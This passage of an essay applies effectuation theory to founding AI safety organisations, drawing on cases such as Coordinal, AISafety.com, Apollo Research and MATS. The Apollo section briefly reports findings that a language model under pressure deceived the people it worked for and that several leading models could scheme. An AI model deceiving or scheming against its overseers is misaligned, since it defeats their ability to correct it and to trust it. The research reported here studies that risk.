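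Bringing in more partners works best when they are the people who could get hurt. A hospital that joined the audit could make the engineers test the agent on realistic patient records, and refuse to rely on the result until they had. But in effectuation, partners choose whether to join, so the people who most fear a project are the least likely to take part. The engineers also couldn't sign up everyone whom faster AI development might harm.

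### The cost of scarce years

Affordable loss also leaves out what founders could have achieved by doing something else. Suppose the two engineers could join an existing safety group and together produce 5 units of value a month. Over four months they would produce 20, so the audit, at its original value of 30, is 10 units better. If they could produce 10 units a month in the other group, the audit is 10 units worse. They could accept losing four months in either case, so the rule allows the audit both times.

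A commenter who disagreed with Kidd argued that people who only want the field to grow can join a big organisation such as Anthropic or DeepMind, which can take on many talented people, though the commenter thought this would often have bad consequences. Kidd doubted that a great founder would do more for AI safety research at one of these organisations than by starting a new research group or training programme.

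Time is also easy to undervalue. Dew and colleagues suggest that people risk time more readily than money, because its value is more ambiguous and it can't be saved for later. They therefore predict that founders will set a higher limit when they count their losses in time. For someone with short AI timelines, this could be a serious mistake. An engineer who is willing to risk four months when they have thirty useful years left could spare only 12 days at the same proportion if they have three. Their affordable loss therefore depends on a forecast of AI timelines, even though they never used one to value the project.

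Losing other people's money may feel less serious for similar reasons. Dew and colleagues expect founders to risk more when the money is an inheritance or a family loan with no fixed repayment date. They give the example of Fred Smith, who started FedEx with a $2 million inheritance and another $2 million that belonged to his sister. A grant could have the same effect on a safety founder. A founder who wastes $200,000 of a funder's money may owe nothing, but another safety group might have used the money well.

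Effectuation offers a way to avoid wasting years on a failing project. Dew and colleagues recommend that founders commit in advance to quitting once they have lost what they said they could afford. They expect this to stop founders from putting more money into a disappointing project to make up for earlier losses, as investors often do. Under this rule, the engineers would lose at most six months, which leaves time for something else even if only three years remain. To decide whether those six months are worth risking, they still have to compare the audit with their next-best option.

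### Projects that need a minimum size

Some projects achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. Dew and colleagues suggest that founders might risk half of what they can afford to lose on a first project, so that they can try a second if it fails. The engineers can afford to lose $40,000, so each attempt would get $20,000. But the audit costs $30,000. If two-thirds of an audit is useless, two attempts would use up the whole $40,000 and finish nothing, while one complete audit would leave them $10,000.

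The problem is worse for larger projects, such as a service that monitors AI agents around the clock. Two people can't staff it, and an agent could do damage while nobody is watching. Young safety groups do run short of money, as Coordinal did. A founder who spends only what they can afford to lose may be accepting a small but certain loss instead of risking a larger one for a chance to achieve something.

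Dew and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They expect affordable-loss founders to invest less than a growing venture needs, and so to miss some of the biggest successes in markets that grow explosively and require a lot of money quickly. They suggest that such ventures may need investors who forecast returns, such as venture capitalists. But the angel investors who emphasised control had no fewer big successes. Dew and colleagues suggest this may be because founders make up for the missing money with unpaid work, borrowed resources and partners. This is less reassuring for ventures that are useless until they are complete than for those that can grow gradually.

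More partners can solve this problem if they commit together. Suppose the monitoring service needs $400,000, and ten partners can each afford to lose $40,000. If only five pay, they lose $200,000 between them and get nothing. The founders can prevent this by asking for pledges that become binding only when the total reaches $400,000. If they ask 15 organisations and each has an 80% chance of pledging, they will get at least ten pledges about 94% of the time. If each has only a 50% chance, that falls to about 15%. When there are too few pledges, the organisations keep their money and the founders lose only the time they spent asking.

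## Can partners be allowed to reshape a safety organisation's goal?

Ten organisations that each pay $40,000 towards a monitoring service will probably want a say in what it monitors, and under effectuation they get one. *Co-creation in effectuation processes* (Mumford and Zettinig, 2022) explains that the only condition for joining is to commit something.

Founders can be this open in an ordinary market because the person who pays is usually the person the product is for. If a diner pays $20 for an omelette, it is probably worth at least $20 to them. When a cook who planned to sell soup switches to omelettes because customers keep asking for them, other people have changed the cook's goal, probably for the better, and the cook didn't need a theory of what makes a good dinner. People do buy things they regret or that harm somebody else, but the cook gets new evidence from each evening's orders.

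### The missing customer

The two engineers' audit is different because it mainly protects hospital patients, while the company that makes the agent pays for it. Suppose the engineers can offer the company a quick audit or a thorough one, with these invented costs and benefits:

| | Quick audit | Thorough audit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| Worth to the company | $35,000 | $40,000 |
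| Worth to patients | $20,000 | $500,000 |

The company would gain $20,000 from the quick audit and lose $10,000 on the thorough one, so it commits to the quick one. If benefits to patients are included, the quick audit is worth $40,000 more than it costs, and the thorough one $490,000 more. If the engineers let their only paying partner shape the project, they do about a twelfth of the good they could have done.

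A grant of just over $30,000 towards the thorough audit would lead the company to choose it. The courts could have the same effect, because the thorough audit would be the better deal if the company expected to pay for more than about 6% of the patients' losses. *Why AI Safety Should Be For-Profit* (2026) relies on this kind of pressure. It argues that lawsuits, fines and nervous investors influence companies more than ethics does, and that cybersecurity became a large industry as breaches became expensive.

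This works for harms that victims can trace to a company with enough money to compensate them, but it works badly for a catastrophe, which no company could pay for. Nearly everyone would benefit from avoiding one whether or not they paid, so few have a reason to buy the protection themselves. Even Geoff Ralston, who invests in safety start-ups and made the case for profit in Transformer, thinks profit alone is unlikely to solve the gravest dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten human survival.

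### Who stands in for the customer

Grant-makers, investors and AI companies pay for most of this work instead. A grant-maker may care about the patients, but often has to learn about the audit from the engineers who want the grant. An investor needs the business to grow. An AI company may want a safer agent, a good press release or a chance to hire the engineers.

A commenter on Kidd's *AI Safety Undervalues Founders* suggested that founders could drift towards work that AI companies like without anyone asking them to. Anyone who wants to build a large organisation needs a large funder. The commenter took this to mean Open Philanthropy and considered its outlook close to Anthropic's. AI companies also confer much of the prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many safety researchers live. The commenter put more trust in "reluctant founders", researchers who start a team because they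 see work that they can't do alone.

Kidd liked the comment and said MATS tries to resist this by choosing mentors who disagree with one another and requiring people to declare conflicts of interest. He expects the problem to shrink as the field becomes larger and more varied.

MATS shows how hard it is to judge quality without a customer. Kidd said that its standards had risen with every programme. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and mentors' ratings of the fellows had gone up. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He thought the typical fellow had become worse, because many could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disputed that, but agreed that more mentors now wanted people who could carry out research and fewer cared about strategy, which he considered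 a good thing. Both could be right about the fellows, since they wanted different skills, and no customer could tell them which skill does more to reduce the risk.

Habryka mainly argued that a founder's own understanding matters much more in AI safety than in an ordinary start-up, because AI safety doesn't have "the forces of the market" on its side. Founders need to understand the situation and notice mistakes for themselves, and he thinks they learn to do this by working on the field's central problems. He would like them either to demonstrate this ability by publishing their thinking or to spend substantial time learning from someone who already has it.

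Kidd agreed that founders should think their ideas through, but said they could do so without publishing research or writing on forums. He also agreed that strong researchers should lead research groups. But he thought people could start training programmes, advocacy groups and product companies without research skills, and that they learn to run an organisation mainly by running one.

Habryka makes the stronger case in this exchange on the need for judgement, because someone has to decide whether a partner's suggestion would help. But even a founder who understands the problem in detail can work in the wrong direction for years without feedback. Habryka himself said that the best organisations had founders who wrote a lot, then added that even this was not a great predictor of success.

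Another commenter's objection applies more directly to effectuation. The most valuable new organisation may be one working on a problem everyone else has missed. Founders won't find that problem by circulating pitches and talking to investors, because the people they ask have missed it too. Partners can commit only to work they see the point of, so a founder who follows their commitments may end up starting the fifth company that tests AI models. Kidd answered that criticism of a pitch can reveal blind spots, and that many funders and founders keep lists of things they want somebody to build. He also saw room for a fifth testing company, since only three or four of a decent size were trying to examine many large and constantly changing models.

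### Is revenue a reality check?

Some people would solve the problem of the missing customer by finding one. Landes and Mawby (2026), in *AI Safety Needs Startups*, argue that researchers can keep an organisation going for years by persuading grant-makers and one another that its work is important. A company whose product nobody buys finds out sooner. They call revenue "a reality check" and say that mission drift, in which an organisation gradually stops pursuing its original purpose, is often useful when that purpose was a bad idea. (Both have an interest in the matter. Landes works for BlueDot, which runs an incubator for such companies, and Mawby is building one.)

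The version on BlueDot Impact's blog lists products that already have plausible buyers, including tools that screen what an AI application writes, monitors for companies that use AI in critical work, and insurance that costs less for safer models. Landes and Mawby add that governments can more easily require a safety measure once companies can buy it. They also note that investors put an estimated $190 billion into AI in 2025, and that one company raised $180 million in a single round, which is comparable to what some of the largest AI safety grant-makers give away in a year.

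The article concedes that markets are terrible at pricing safety and that many start-ups with a strong safety case will drift into making AI more capable. One reader called the record of safety companies very bad and said they almost always make things worse. A reply defending the article said there were too few examples to show a pattern. It granted that Anthropic, the strongest example, had accelerated AI, but noted that Anthropic had also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

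Revenue can test only part of a safety company's theory of change. Suppose its engineers build a monitor and estimate a 50% chance that companies will use it and, if they do, a 40% chance that it will prevent serious harm. Together, these estimates give the monitor a 20% chance of preventing serious harm (0.5 × 0.4). If companies buy the monitor, that chance rises to 40% because its adoption is no longer in doubt.

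But perhaps companies buy it only after the engineers make it raise fewer alarms, which cuts the chance of preventing harm to 15%. The engineers then have paying customers but a project that is less likely to work than before. Their accounts would look the same in both cases. *Don't default to nonprofit*, another argument for safety companies, sensibly rejects profit as the aim of a safety company but suggests it can serve as "a useful proxy" for the real aim.

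Jacques Thibodeau had spent three years looking for a company worth starting when he asked for advice online. *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* (Thibodeau, 2025) reports that people in AI safety gave him completely different answers about the same idea, and that one person might reverse their opinion within a month. They might object that testing models would be doing the AI companies' work for them, or that automating research would make AI more capable. Outside cybersecurity and testing, he found it hard to think of important safety work with a large enough market. His group, Coordinal Research, had been moving towards becoming a nonprofit, but he still wondered whether a company could bring more money into the field.

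The replies didn't settle much. One reader asked who the customer would be, and why an AI company with more money and better tools would buy from a start-up when it seemed to be making little effort to solve the problem itself. Another wrote that every for-profit company started by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, but later narrowed the claim to companies building general-purpose frontier AI. Someone replied with the names of two companies that seemed to be doing good work on protecting models against misuse. Thibodeau's experience suggests that opinions from the field are a poor substitute for customers, partly because people lose nothing by changing them, whereas a partner who has lent a colleague for six months has at least had to think about the decision.

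### OpenAI and its investors

OpenAI is the best-known case of an organisation changing its structure to raise money. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 and said that freedom from financial obligations would help it focus on benefiting humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. It said that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that it knew of no legal structure that struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

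In 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but not now that there were many strong competitors. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and about a quarter of its shares.

Readers of Thibodeau's post argued about whether the cap had ever been a good safeguard. One suggested that a start-up could remove its incentive to grow beyond $1 billion by selling someone the right to buy the company at that price. When another replied that OpenAI had tried something similar, the first said that OpenAI had instead given itself a reason to reach the cap. That seems right for the early years, when someone who invested $10 million could still hope for $1 billion, so the cap would restrain nobody until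 the company was enormous.

Elon Musk, an early donor who later started a rival AI company, sued. He claimed that he had given $38 million for the safe development of AI, and that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, betrayed that mission by creating a company now worth more than $850 billion, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. Musk lost in 2026, but the case was decided on narrow legal questions, so his defeat doesn't show that OpenAI kept to that mission.

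In *AI #161 Part 2*, Mowshowitz complains that the restructuring "robbed" the foundation of most of its value. He notes that the foundation is still worth over $100 billion but promised to spend less than 1% of this in 2026, mostly on causes unrelated to the risks of extremely advanced AI. He also quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who was more positive, which he attributes to her having expected nothing.

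OpenAI's defenders can reply that a small nonprofit would have had little influence over the most advanced systems, and that the foundation now has far more to spend than its donors gave. Nobody knows whether the investors' money served the mission, because that depends on what OpenAI and its competitors would have done without it.

The story also probably does not count against effectuation in particular. OpenAI was following causal logic when it forecast that staying at the front of AI research would take billions and looked for investors to fit that plan. An organisation that sticks to an expensive goal can become as dependent on its funders as one that lets partners choose the goal.

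### Partners who commit from belief

Musk described his donation as a contribution to a cause. Mumford and Zettinig argue that research on effectuation has neglected commitments like this because it assumes that partners want to gain something. They borrow the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between actions people take to get a result and actions they take because they consider them right, whatever the chance of success. They combine this with the difference between causal and effectual logic to get four kinds of commitment, which the table illustrates with invented partners.

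| Commitment | Partner in the engineers' audit | Likely effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A company that needs an audit to win a contract | Adds a definite goal, which may clash with the engineers' |
| Effectual | A head of security who lends a colleague to see what comes of it | Adds loose aims that everyone can negotiate |
| State-belief (the partner thinks a certain future is right) | A retired doctor who donates because patients deserve privacy | Reinforces the existing goal |
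| Change-belief (the partner thinks making change is right) | A programmer who wants to shake up how companies test software | Suggests new directions, with little effect unless others agree |

The doctor's kind of commitment looks the most useful for protecting a mission. Mumford and Zettinig expect such partners to limit how a venture pursues its goal without changing the goal. In their example, an investor who believes in sustainable fashion invests in a young venture before it has worked out the details. The investment makes the founders less likely to turn to fast fashion, even if the investor never tries to control them. But if the founders change the goal anyway, such a partner may see it as a betrayal, as Musk did.

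Mumford and Zettinig also predict that partners who calculate their gains will mostly stay away while a venture is unpredictable, and join once its direction is clear. If so, a safety organisation would face the most pressure to change its goal when it starts to succeed. OpenAI roughly fits this pattern, since it had donors first and investors later. However, the article is purely theoretical and leaves the prediction untested.

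Partners who commit from belief may not check whether the project works, which is a serious weakness. The doctor might keep donating after the audit has stopped finding anything, because she still cares about privacy. The company that needs a contract would complain about a useless report much sooner, at least if its own customer read it. The engineers may therefore want both partners, so they can use the doctor's money for the thorough tests that the company wouldn't buy.

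### Fixing the mission and negotiating the rest

A founder could keep the mission fixed and let partners change only the projects and methods. Suppose the engineers' mission is to reduce the harm that AI agents do to people who never chose to use them. They then receive three offers:

- A hospital will share realistic test records if the audit covers medical data as well as passwords.
- An AI company will pay $200,000 to turn the audit into practice tasks that make its agents better at office work.
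- Another company will give them full access to its agent if it can decide which results they publish.

The engineers can accept the hospital's offer, which changes the project but serves the mission. They should refuse the second unless they have a good argument that the training would also protect outsiders. The third is difficult because publication can affect the mission, even though it looks like a question of method. If the company hides a serious leak, the people the engineers meant to protect will never hear of it. The engineers could offer to keep results private for 90 days while the company fixes any problems, but insist on publishing afterwards.

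The mission has to be narrow enough to rule something out. OpenAI still describes its mission as making sure that very capable AI benefits all of humanity, and people who disagree with each other about nearly everything it has done can all appeal to those words. It would help the engineers more to write down early a few things they would refuse to do for any partner. Like a pass mark, these limits are easier to set honestly before someone offers $200,000 to change them.

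Much of this is still effectuation, which according to Mumford and Zettinig begins with "generalized aspirations" as well as means. Sarma's radio-tag group kept its original aim while its partners changed much else.

The compromise departs from effectuation when a partner wants to change the aspiration. An effectual founder could follow the partner into office software and count the result as a success, but the engineers can't. To decide whether an offer serves the mission, they have to predict its effects on people outside the partnership. That prediction is causal reasoning, and it requires the understanding of the problem that Habryka wanted founders to have. They will also lose some partners by keeping the mission fixed, including a few who would have improved it.

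The engineers' limits will mean little if their organisation can't survive a partner's departure. Suppose it spends $30,000 a month and has $90,000 in reserve. If one company provides all its income and leaves after the engineers refuse a demand, they have three months to replace it. If that company provides only $10,000 a month and the other partners stay, the engineers have nine months. They can apply affordable loss to partners as well as to money by not relying on any one partner so heavily that they couldn't refuse its demands.

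## What does the record of AI safety organisations show?

The founders of four AI safety organisations have publicly described how their organisations began and what they later changed. Two, Coordinal Research and the start-up AISafety.com, failed, while Apollo Research and MATS grew. None of the founders seems to have set out to use effectuation, so matching their decisions to its five principles is a matter of interpretation.

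The accounts are also selective. The founders wrote or spoke after learning how things had turned out, and Apollo asks for donations in its updates. Most founders who fail probably never explain why in public. The cases overlap, because the founders of both Coordinal and Apollo had been MATS fellows. These four stories can show how an effectual habit might help or hurt a safety organisation, but they can't show how often that happens.

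### Coordinal Research

Ronak Mehta finished a MATS fellowship in autumn 2024 and left his job as a machine-learning engineer. He began causally, scoring possible projects on several weighted factors, and chose a platform for automating safety research. A researcher would ask it to repeat an experiment from a paper with some change, and AI agents would write the code, run the experiment and report the results. Mehta thought AI would speed up research whatever anyone did, and he wanted safety research to benefit early.

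Mehta joined Catalyze Impact, a London incubator that took in eleven organisations that winter. His first co-founder match there did not last, and in early 2025 he teamed up with Jacques Thibodeau. They pitched to four grant-makers and got nothing. In April, somebody at a shared office put Mehta back in touch with a funder who had already turned both of them down. He spent three hours on one email, and the funder invested $125,000 in return for future shares.

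Mehta estimates that more than half of such a sum goes on computing and contractors. The remainder, at most $62,500, would pay two people about $5,200 a month each for half a year, in one of America's most expensive regions. They spent cautiously and did not commit to a single plan. They ran workshops for MATS, built prototypes of two different products and joined an accelerator. There, Mehta concluded that a safety company could attract strong investment only by giving up much of its safety goal.

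Mehta and Thibodeau parted in October. Mehta started working with a second co-founder in November, and they parted in late January 2026. He then tried one last time, alone, to finish the platform and show that its agents could do research. On RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks from METR, he raised the agents' average score from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, spending about $30,000. But when he showed the platform to a friend, the friend couldn't work out how to use it.

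By then Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could do much of what Mehta had built by hand, and newer models soon matched his benchmark scores. Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had shown interest, so he sent it a one-year budget of $1 million. It declined in April, saying he had too little research experience. He had already decided to stop unless somebody paid for the work.

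Mehta's frugality kept Coordinal running but too small to do what he wanted. His best evidence cost about a quarter of what the investor had put in, and it came from a model dated May 2025, so he could have started collecting it some nine months earlier. He now suspects that a grant too small for a project can do harm, because the founders keep trying but can't finish. Careful spending also didn't cap his losses. He spent about $5,000 a month of his own money while he waited for grant decisions that took half a year, and he stopped because of exhaustion rather than at a limit set in advance.

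Other parts of effectuation might have helped him. He rarely showed anyone the platform because it never seemed good enough, so few users had the chance to commit to it or change it. In the first month, he could have asked a safety researcher to bring a real experiment and spend an afternoon with him watching the agents attempt it. He would have seen the researcher's confusion that afternoon instead of a year later.

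A forecast might also have helped, and Mehta already had most of it. If AI was going to speed up research regardless, the companies making the AI were likely to sell tools for that, and they had far more engineers. A founder who reasoned this way in early 2025 might have skipped the platform and gone straight to the experiments, or looked for something the companies had no reason to build.

Mehta also refused to estimate how much his work would reduce the risk from AI, because he thought such numbers were meaningless. He now thinks he probably should have given them, since funders didn't find his argument as obvious as he did. One reader told him this was the wrong lesson, because arbitrary numbers are a bad guide to action. The refusal may have hurt his early applications, but the one funder whose reason he reports objected to something else.

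### AISafety.com

The other failed start-up had a paying customer within months. Its founder, Søren Elverlin, was a software developer who began to take short AI timelines seriously in early 2021. He didn't feel able to do technical alignment research, so he looked for a contribution that suited his skills. With three people, he planned to automate office work for companies using GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. In exchange, the companies would supply data for alignment research. Elverlin says in *Retrospective* that he put in about $55,000, took no salary and gave the venture a 20% chance of success.

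In spring 2022 a personal contact got him a first contract, at $1,300 a month, for software that checked Word documents. The customer was very satisfied, but the contract provided none of the data he wanted. That data was supposed to come from a larger project to sort a department's email and pass tasks to the right people.

The data mattered because Elverlin thought language models in general might be bad at strategic reasoning, which would affect how soon they could become dangerous. Elverlin based this idea on GPT-3, which could follow an office procedure but failed to notice when a sensible person would depart from it, for example to win an unusually profitable order.

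Several things went wrong at about the same time. The customer's own automation department started a rival project, the manager who had to approve the purchase stalled for a month, and Microsoft was preparing to put language models into Office. Experiments with GPT-4 then suggested that the failures had come from GPT-3's limited ability rather than anything deeper. Elverlin closed the business in April 2023, after 18 months.

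This is fairly close to textbook effectuation, with a modest stake, familiar skills and a customer found through a friend. It also shows that a real commitment can test the wrong assumption. The customer's monthly payment showed that somebody wanted documents checked, but it didn't test the link to alignment, which remained a guess until GPT-4 undermined it.

The low stake let Elverlin stop without ruin, and he says he learned a lot. But the $55,000 doesn't include his lost pay. If his old job had paid $80,000 a year, 18 months without it would have cost him another $120,000. One reader suggested he could have done the customer's work by hand at first, to see whether anybody would buy the service before he automated it. Elverlin agreed that this might have let the start-up fail faster, which he called "highly desirable".

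### Apollo Research

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, approached founding in small steps. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's early grant record, *Marius Hobbhahn*, describes a nine-month stipend for independent safety research alongside his doctorate. He joined MATS in the winter of 2022–23. On MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, he says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because its future founders could learn about one another's work and character there before committing to anything.

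Apollo Research began on a much larger scale. When it announced its launch in May 2023, it had a team of eight, some starting money and a $1.4 million gap in its first-year budget. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 the next month. The founders also predicted that AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' aims would be a crucial step towards many catastrophes. They planned to detect such deception by testing how models behave and studying what happens inside them (interpretability).

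Apollo's written theory of change had four routes to a safer world: research that others could use, audits of companies' models, public demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and technical advice to governments. The first route would work even if no AI company gave Apollo access to its models. The founders left other things open, including the legal form, and said they wanted to "fail fast" on their early interpretability ideas.

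Apollo's first prominent project, a demonstration for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, showed that a language model under pressure could deceive the people it worked for. The British government's AI safety institute later paid Apollo to develop tests for deception. By the end of its first year, Apollo had money from seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts.

Apollo Research (2024) lists mistakes as well. The team kept its interpretability work secret for six months because it feared helping companies build more powerful AI, and the lack of feedback did more harm than it had expected. It also tried to invent a new interpretability framework in about nine months, with mostly negative results. Another project aimed to show from start to finish how training could make a model deceptive, but the team cut it back to a small part of the original question.

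Apollo then made good use of an unwelcome result. Until about November 2024, it had mainly built tests meant to show that a model was unable to scheme. According to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), several leading models could scheme, so the team stopped relying on inability to scheme as a general argument for safety. It began asking how much harm a scheming model could do, and planned to work next on containing one.

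Other changes went against Apollo's plans. In that update, Apollo said it hoped to become a major centre for interpretability outside the AI companies. The co-founder who led that work is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, but none for interpretability. Apollo had also expected to leave its fiscal sponsor in early 2025, just after its American arm gained nonprofit status. It instead left a year later, as a public benefit corporation with outside investors.

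To protect its mission, Apollo Research reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put that mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats in January 2026, so it had only one such director, Daniel Kokotajlo.

Apollo Research has focused more on prediction over time. In 2026, its first priority became studying whether and how future models will scheme, because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. It also keeps finding partners who make substantial commitments. The organisation's *About Apollo* announces a pilot in which six Apollo staff work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on their findings.

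### MATS

MATS started smaller, in late 2021, when a student-oriented group at Stanford, working with one mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, took promising people from an online course in AI safety. The group paid them to read for ten hours a week over six weeks and to rewrite an existing piece of research more clearly. Those who did well could go on to two months of original work. The organisers' announcement that December left much undecided, but stated the long-term aim of creating a self-sustaining community that would train new alignment researchers and help them find jobs.

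Ryan Kidd was one of the five people in the pilot. He says in an interview for the podcast Into AI Safety that he visited the organisers in Berkeley with a list of things he would do differently, and that they invited him to help run the next round. The organisers later left, and Kidd and a colleague took over leadership of the organisation. Kidd is a good example of a self-selecting partner because he joined by doing the work.

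Kidd chose the next mentors from people whose writing had influenced him or who happened to work in the same offices. When the programme grew to 30 participants, and then received funding for 60, he began to see this as an arbitrary way to steer a whole field, so he had a committee of experts choose the mentors instead. For one recent summer, 275 people applied to be mentors, and 30 advisers helped review the applications.

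From the start, Kidd also tried to work out how Open Philanthropy made its funding decisions and to do the same thing better, so he recruited committee members from among the experts it would have consulted. Open Philanthropy had recommended $195,000 for the pilot. Its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists $1,008,127 for the second cohort, about five times as much. When his interviewer worried that MATS was choosing research to suit its funder, Kidd answered that there was more back-and-forth in the early days, but that MATS had made its own selections for at least two and a half years.

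Predicting what a funder will do is not very effectual, although it is much easier than predicting AI. Timing also helped. Kidd recalls that nearly everybody's project got money in the summer of 2022, and he thinks MATS is one of the few from that period still doing well. He credits its survival partly to ordinary good management, such as having a human resources department.

MATS has trained more than 527 researchers and has added programmes in policy, biosecurity and founding organisations. According to MATS, 10% of those who finished before 2025 co-founded safety start-ups that were still active. One of these co-founders, Jesse Hoogland, became interested during MATS in how AI systems develop as they train. He helped to organise two conferences on the subject, which led to a research agenda, and he now runs Timaeus, an organisation that pursues it. Of all these examples, his route is probably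 the closest to the effectual cycle.

### Reading the cases against the principles

| | Coordinal | AISafety.com | Apollo | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird in hand | Engineering skill, but a plan that needed a whole team | Software skills and a personal contact | Colleagues and research ideas from MATS | One mentor and graduates of an online course |
| Affordable loss | Low spending with no clear stopping point | Modest savings, but 18 months without pay | Others' money, with six months kept in reserve | A pilot paid for by grants |
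| Crazy quilt | One investor and almost no users | A customer who never supplied the data | Governments, AI companies and donors | A participant who became a director |
| Lemonade | Found it hard to change course | Stopped when GPT-4 undercut the theory | Turned a bad result into a new question | Carried on after its first organisers left |
| Pilot in the plane | Competed with tools from AI companies | Depended on one company's decision | Helped to create demand for outside testing | Trained people who founded other groups |

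The two survivors look more effectual, especially in their partners, but they also had more money and better connections from the beginning.

In three of the four accounts, the founders regret showing their work too late. Mehta held his back out of perfectionism. Elverlin kept his start-up as quiet as he could because he strongly opposed advancing AI, which made it much harder to find customers and money. Apollo stayed secret for six months for a similar reason. Founders who fear that their work could be misused can't simply follow effectuation's advice to talk to everyone, but they could show it to a few people they trust.

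The clearest difference between the failures and the survivors is how better AI affected them. It made Coordinal's tools redundant and removed the reason for Elverlin's experiments, but it gave Apollo more to test and MATS more people who wanted to enter the field. A founder could have foreseen this by asking whether the project would be worth more or less if models became much better within two years, without needing a date for any milestone or METR's trend line. Answering that question still takes a small forecast, which is easier to make in hindsight, and even Apollo had to replace its early tests when models improved.

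### What funders and incubators ask for

In September 2023, four months after Apollo's launch, Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) advised prospective founders to start more cautiously than Apollo had. He suggested that two to five people could work together for half a year on independent funding, copying or extending someone else's research if they had no great ideas of their own. If it went badly, they could disband with no hard feelings. He wanted funders to offer a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year. For two people, that would total 1.6 to 4.8 times what Coordinal raised.

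Hobbhahn argued that failed organisations would waste little, because many of the people in them would otherwise have had no chance to work on AI safety. He guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them, though he admitted he had no solid method. Coordinal's case partly supports his argument. Mehta had left a job unrelated to safety, so the field lost little when he failed, but he bore much of the loss himself.

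Ajeya Cotra, who then handled technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, replied that she was the only person there who worked mainly on them. She also said that the organisation set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to study or change careers, because new organisations often brought complications. Grantmakers have since become scarcer than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from Coefficient Giving, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars within several years, but rely on very few advisers to find and check projects. Those advisers also headhunt founders for projects they want to see.

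Founders therefore have to persuade a few busy people. Kidd says researchers can follow a standard path of good papers and strong references, while the path for founders is far less clear. In his experience, founders need references from respected researchers and some credible work to show. Funders may then give them enough money to spend three to six months building a first version. Halfway through its programme, MATS asks fellows for a research plan, the danger it addresses and a theory of change, and uses their answers to help decide who gets an extension.

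Incubators ask for similar things but put more weight on the team. Manifund's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* describes Catalyze's original design, in which participants developed a proposal through assignments and tested possible co-founders by working with them. They then spent two months in London and pitched to donors near the end. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* offers new nonprofits roughly $50,000 to $300,000.

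Much of this is compatible with effectuation. Working with a possible co-founder for a month limits what a founder can lose while finding out whether the partnership will last, although Mehta's experience shows that the partnership can still go wrong later. A theory of change is causal, but a founder can revise it after each round of commitments. An estimate of impact is harder to reconcile with effectuation, though it needn't be falsely precise. In his application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many small safety projects, Elverlin estimated that his start-up had a 60% chance of failing, and the fund still granted him $50,000.

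Whether staged funding lets a founder take small steps depends heavily on how long each decision takes. According to Granted AI, a directory of grants, Coefficient Giving's call for technical safety research starts with a 300-word expression of interest. Applicants hear back within two weeks, and those who submit a full proposal get a decision about two months later. The whole process takes roughly 11 weeks, plus the time to write the proposal.

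| Length of first stage | If the next decision takes 11 weeks | If it takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | Apply by week 2 | Apply three months before starting |
| Six months | Apply by week 15 | Apply on the first day |

A founder with three months' money who faces an 11-week wait for more has to apply before having anything to report. With six months' money, the same founder has 15 weeks to build something, show it to people and collect commitments before applying. If the wait is as long as Mehta's, even six months' money leaves no time to learn anything before applying again, unless the founder can live on savings in between.

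Founders may find the first step easier to fund if they don't call it an organisation. Hobbhahn had a personal stipend and then a fellowship before he asked for $1.4 million. Mehta wonders whether he should have applied for money as an independent researcher and avoided setting up a company, doing the paperwork and searching for a co-founder.
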